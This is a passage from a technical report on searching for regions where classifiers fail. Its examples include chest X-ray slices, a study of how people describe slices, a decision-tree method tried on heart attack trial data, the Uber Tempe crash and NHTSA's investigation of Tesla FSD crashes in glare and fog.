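| Accuracy if only that share differed | 65% to 90% | 83% to 89% |
| Groups with significantly different accuracy | 11 | 8 |

The paper's main result is that the clusters have the wider range of accuracy. But a classifier with the same miss and false-alarm rates in every cluster would have shown almost the same range, because enlarged hearts are much more common in some clusters than in others and the classifier misses more than half of them.

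Bissoto and colleagues recognise this problem and point out that sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts found, also varied, from 10% to 98%. Sensitivity does not depend on how common the disease is, but it does depend on how the groups were made, and the clustering used the classifier's own predictions. A group made up entirely of positive predictions has a sensitivity of 100% and clears none of the healthy patients, whatever the images show. The worst cluster comes close to this, with a sensitivity of 98% and only 2% of healthy patients cleared, so its accuracy of 61% is just the share of its patients who have an enlarged heart. This effect distorts the AUC less, and only this cluster had an AUC significantly different from the rest.

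A cluster that the researchers associate with heavy men is more worrying. The classifier detected only 10% (±10 points) of the enlarged hearts in this cluster. Its accuracy there was still 89%, slightly above the overall 87%, because few of these patients had the disease. A search on the error indicator would therefore not have flagged this cluster, although a separate search for misses could have found it.

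Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients with such characteristics to a doctor instead of relying on the classifier, but many other patients share those characteristics. In a second run with a medical embedding, the classifier had a sensitivity of 17% on one cluster, labelled "older patients". For everyone over 60 in the test data, its sensitivity was 45%, close to the overall figure. Flagging older patients would therefore mostly catch people on whom the classifier does no worse than usual. Flagging by cluster membership would be more precise, and the method can assign a new image to a cluster without knowing the diagnosis, but then nobody can say what the flagged patients have in common.

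The researchers also retrained the classifier to do better on a cluster that contained many pacemakers. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on patients with and without an enlarged heart) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images known to show a pacemaker. There were only 200 of these images, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

### What people conclude from a slice

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can describe a discovered slice correctly. The slices were clusters of photographs, not boxes, and the model was a network that detects everyday objects. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), the researchers produced four slices with Domino, four with a similar method called PlaneSpot, and four by randomly sampling the model's misses, for a total of 60.

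Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For every slice, they saw the top 20 images with the misses marked, described a group on which they thought the model did badly, selected the images that fitted their description, and rated how hard it was to write. Three students saw each slice, and together the students wrote 180 descriptions.

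The researchers then checked the descriptions on other images, using CLIP to rank photographs by how well they matched each description. They went through the top results by hand and kept up to 40 that did match. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the same object. They could not find 15 matching images for 44 of the descriptions, so the correctness figures cover the other 136.

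| | Random misses | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Students found the slices from both methods easier to describe than the random misses. The correctness of their descriptions differed statistically significantly only between Domino and the random misses. Students who looked through the random misses, which were chosen without any search, still reached a correct description about a third of the time.

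Most importantly, Johnson and colleagues found no connection between how many images in a slice fitted its description and whether the description was correct. A description was correct if the model did badly on images matching it. The rank correlation was 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Many researchers had assumed that if most images in a slice share a description, the model must do badly on whatever matches it.

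For example, suppose a model misses 30% of giraffes, whether or not they stand behind a fence. Among 200 images of giraffes behind fences, it misses about 60. A method that groups similar-looking errors can easily fill a slice with 20 of those 60. "Giraffes behind fences" then describes every image in the slice, although fences don't affect the error rate. Johnson and colleagues likewise explain that these methods look for groups with many errors, so they tend to select the errors within a group and leave out the successes.

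The three students also disagreed with each other. They gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza, and three different descriptions for 30% of the slices.

Professional engineers might do better, particularly if they could test an idea on more images before settling on it, as several students said they wanted to. The study is small, but it supports one of the main arguments for boxes. A box's description is the rule that decides which cases belong to it, so its density reflects the successes as well as the errors. The giraffe mistake can recur only if someone paraphrases the rule, for example by turning "camera 3 between 22:00 and 04:00" into "night", or if a second model assigns the tags and tends to pick unusual images.

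### Boxes for heart attack patients

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) uses decision-tree leaves as boxes. Its method, utree, grows the tree on named clinical features to find patients for whom a risk model's predictions are too high or too low.

To choose a feature to split on, utree lines up the patients by that feature and compares the cumulative share of actual deaths with the cumulative share of predicted deaths. If $y_i$ is 1 when patient $i$ died and $\hat s_i$ is the predicted risk, the statistic for feature $j$ is

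$$T_j = \max_z \left| \frac{\sum_{i:\, z_{ij} \le z} y_i}{\sum_i y_i} - \frac{\sum_{i:\, z_{ij} \le z} \hat s_i}{\sum_i \hat s_i} \right| .$$

If patients up to the age of 60 account for 20% of the deaths but 30% of the predicted deaths, the statistic for age is at least 0.10. The method computes a p-value for each feature by shuffling the patients' outcome-prediction pairs 500 times. It splits on the feature with the smallest p-value, at the value where the gap between the two shares is largest, and repeats this within each part until no feature is significant. Because the statistic compares shares, it isn't affected when a model overestimates every patient's risk by the same factor.

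In simulations with no real difference between patients, utree made a split in about 5% of runs, as intended. With 1,000 patients and large planted errors, it made a split in 94% of runs. It was worse at recovering combinations of features than single features, which matters because the purpose of a box search is to find combinations.

Neher and Wolfson applied the method to GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments that ran in 15 countries from 1990 to 1993. They split 30,510 patients into 20% for fitting six models that predict death within 30 days, 60% for growing the trees and 20% for checking the results. The models performed similarly on average, with AUCs of about 0.78 to 0.82, but the trees found large groups with inaccurate predictions. For one of the more detailed models, predicted risk was substantially too low for 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer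 for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. It was too high for 5,993 patients in the United States who had none of several warning signs. Most groups were defined by three or more features.

The choice of measure changed the boxes. Age, sex, blood pressure and Killip class (a grade of heart failure) appeared under all the measures. Country and delay before treatment appeared consistently only in the search for inaccurate risk estimates, and much less in the search for missed deaths. So whoever chooses what to count as a failure partly decides, before the search begins, which failures matter.

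The errors estimated on the data used to grow the trees correlated closely with those estimated on the held-out patients, and more closely after the researchers dropped leaves with fewer than 50 people. This is good evidence that many of the boxes were real, but weaker evidence that they were harmful. No doctor was using these six models to treat the patients, and Neher and Wolfson say that whether a difference in performance is unfair depends on how people use the model.

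Acting on a model's predictions can also make them look wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 20% risk of death, doctors respond with a treatment that halves it, and 10% die. The model now appears to overestimate the risk, and a search may report a failure region where the model did the most good. To avoid this, utree estimates how many patients would have died without the treatment. It combines a model of outcomes with a model of who gets treated, and the estimate is sound if either model is right. GUSTO-I assigned patients to drugs at random, which made the estimate easy. With ordinary hospital records, the estimate can be wrong if doctors chose treatments for reasons they didn't record.

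### The Tempe crash

Crash records show which failures led to harm, but not how often the same conditions occurred without incident. The two US agencies whose records are discussed below did not consider box searches, so the analysis of what a search could have found is this report's own.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers a crash in Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The road was dry and had street lighting. The table combines details from the report and a news summary, *Blind Spot*.

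| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects the woman. The car is travelling at 45 mph, so she is over 100 metres away. |
| 1.5 | She is partly in the car's lane. The system treats her as a stationary object and plans to steer around her. |
| Slightly later | The system classifies her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and drops the plan. |
| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road. |
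| 0.2 | The system alerts the operator that it is slowing down. |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer. The car is still travelling at 39 mph. |

A box defined by distance and light would have misidentified the problem here, because the system detected the pedestrian from far away despite the dark road. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), it changed its classification of her several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. *Blind Spot* explains that the system also discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed.

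A more useful box would need one feature for whether a pedestrian is pushing something and another for the distance to the nearest crossing. An engineer can calculate the distance from a map and the car's position. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* puts the crash about 400 feet (120 metres) from an intersection. Whether the pedestrian is pushing something needs a human label or a tag from a second model. With both features in the table, a search could have found the region if the test data contained enough people pushing bicycles across the middle of a block. The data probably didn't, since clearing even one region takes dozens of cases. A simulator could have supplied those cases, but only if someone had included a pushed bicycle among its settings.

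The error indicator would also have had to be defined carefully. A test that scored single frames might have accepted "bicycle" as a plausible label for a woman with a bicycle. The errors were dangerous because the labels kept changing. A search for this failure would need one row per encounter, with an error recorded whenever the predicted path differed too much from the real one.

The other causes of the crash would not have appeared in any table of classifier errors. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had designed its system not to use emergency braking to soften an unavoidable collision, and had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. The NTSB also criticised Uber's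 safety culture. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of safety drivers per car to one.

Still, better recognition alone might have prevented the collision. Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified the woman and begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact. Uber was assessing its own product, but the claim is plausible given how early the system detected her. A failure region can be worth fixing even if several other safeguards should have prevented the harm.

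### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

A second set of records looks much more like the cases that box searches are built for. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). Four cars had crashed with FSD engaged after entering areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and one of them had killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* described these conditions as relatively common.

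NHTSA had counted nine crashes by March 2026, when it extended its investigation of Tesla's FSD (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). FSD relies entirely on cameras and has a separate function that should detect when their view is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this function did not detect the conditions or gave no alert until just before the impact. According to Tesla's own analysis, an update might have made a difference in three of the nine. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

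Some of the features that a box would need are easy to obtain:

| Condition | Feature for the box | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | Height of the sun, and angle between the sun and the direction of travel | Calculated from time, position and heading |
| Fog or smoke | Visibility in metres | Roadside sensors, or an estimate from the images |
| Airborne dust | Visibility on that stretch of road | Probably only an estimate from the images |

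Glare is dangerous only when the sun's compass direction nearly matches the car's heading. As with the contrast strip, a search therefore needs the difference between the two as a feature. The search could then return "sun below 10 degrees and within 20 degrees of straight ahead", which a car can check before the glare begins.

An engineer could search two classifiers here, the one that detects vehicles and pedestrians and the one that decides whether visibility is too poor. The investigation concerns the second. To find its failures, an engineer needs images that people have labelled as clear or degraded without seeing what FSD did. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility partly as conditions that stop the system from classifying objects properly. That definition suits a defect investigation but would be circular in a search, because any region defined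 by failures automatically has a high error rate. The same letter asks Tesla for information that would provide better features for the search, including the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

With the right labels, a search could probably have found these regions before the crashes. It is less clear that a search was needed to identify the hazard, since drivers have always known that low sun and fog are dangerous, and Tesla had built a function to detect such conditions. The search could still have added the height of the sun or the density of fog at which that function stops working, which is important for deciding when the system should hand over control.

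Knowing about a hazard also doesn't remove it. US regulators began investigating Tesla crashes into parked emergency vehicles about five years ago, and a recall of about 2 million cars followed, according to Digital Trends. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in California and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Tesla's FSD software engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on, so the crash may have nothing to do with it.

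### Simple conditions and missing ones

The glare investigation suggests that dangerous failures often happen under conditions a box can describe, while the Tempe crash and the collapsed-lung example suggest that the important feature is often missing from the table. Two crash records can't show which is more common, and the way such records come about also biases the comparison.

NHTSA opened its investigation because four crashes had an obvious condition in common. Without one, they would probably not have been investigated together, so official records tend to overstate how often failures follow simple conditions. The records also leave out the hazards that developers found and fixed before release. Those may well have been the simplest, so the failures that remain on the road could be harder to describe than the average failure. These two effects work in opposite directions, and nobody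 has measured either.

The medical studies suggest that a box search can be limited by which features the data records. A search could have found the weakness on collapsed lungs if the data had recorded chest drains, since one condition is enough to describe it, but a radiologist had to notice that drains mattered. The Fraunhofer search likewise depended on experts who listed the features first. A box could describe the region in these cases, so adding features after someone has looked through the unexplained errors would probably help more than a better search algorithm.

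### Later incidents

None of these studies tested the regions it found against later incidents, and no other published study appears to have done so. Johnson and colleagues tested theirs on other photographs from the same collection, Bissoto and colleagues on a separate part of the same dataset, and Neher and Wolfson on other patients from the same trial. These checks can show that a region is real, but not that harm will occur there.

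A direct test would finalize a list of boxes before a classifier is deployed, record how often each box's conditions occur, and count the later incidents inside and outside the boxes. It should also compare the boxes with a list of hazards that experts wrote without a search. If the experts' list covers just as many of the later incidents, the search has added little.

Such a test needs many incidents. Suppose the pedestrian box holds 1% of encounters but 8% of incidents. With nine incidents, the number in NHTSA's investigation, there would be a 47% chance that none came from the box. With 35, two or more inside the box would be statistically significant, and there would be a 78% chance of seeing that many. Near misses are more common than crashes and could be used instead if they happen under the same conditions.

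Acting on the boxes would spoil the test, because if a company stops operating in a region, no incidents will occur there and the box will look like a false alarm. The effective treatment in the heart attack example causes the same problem. A regulator could avoid this by rerunning a search on the test data that a company held before a series of crashes, then checking whether the crashes fall inside the resulting boxes. For the glare investigation, that would require the sun's position and the visibility for every test case, as well as a complete list of crashes. Tesla has told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels prevented it from identifying the crashes consistently.
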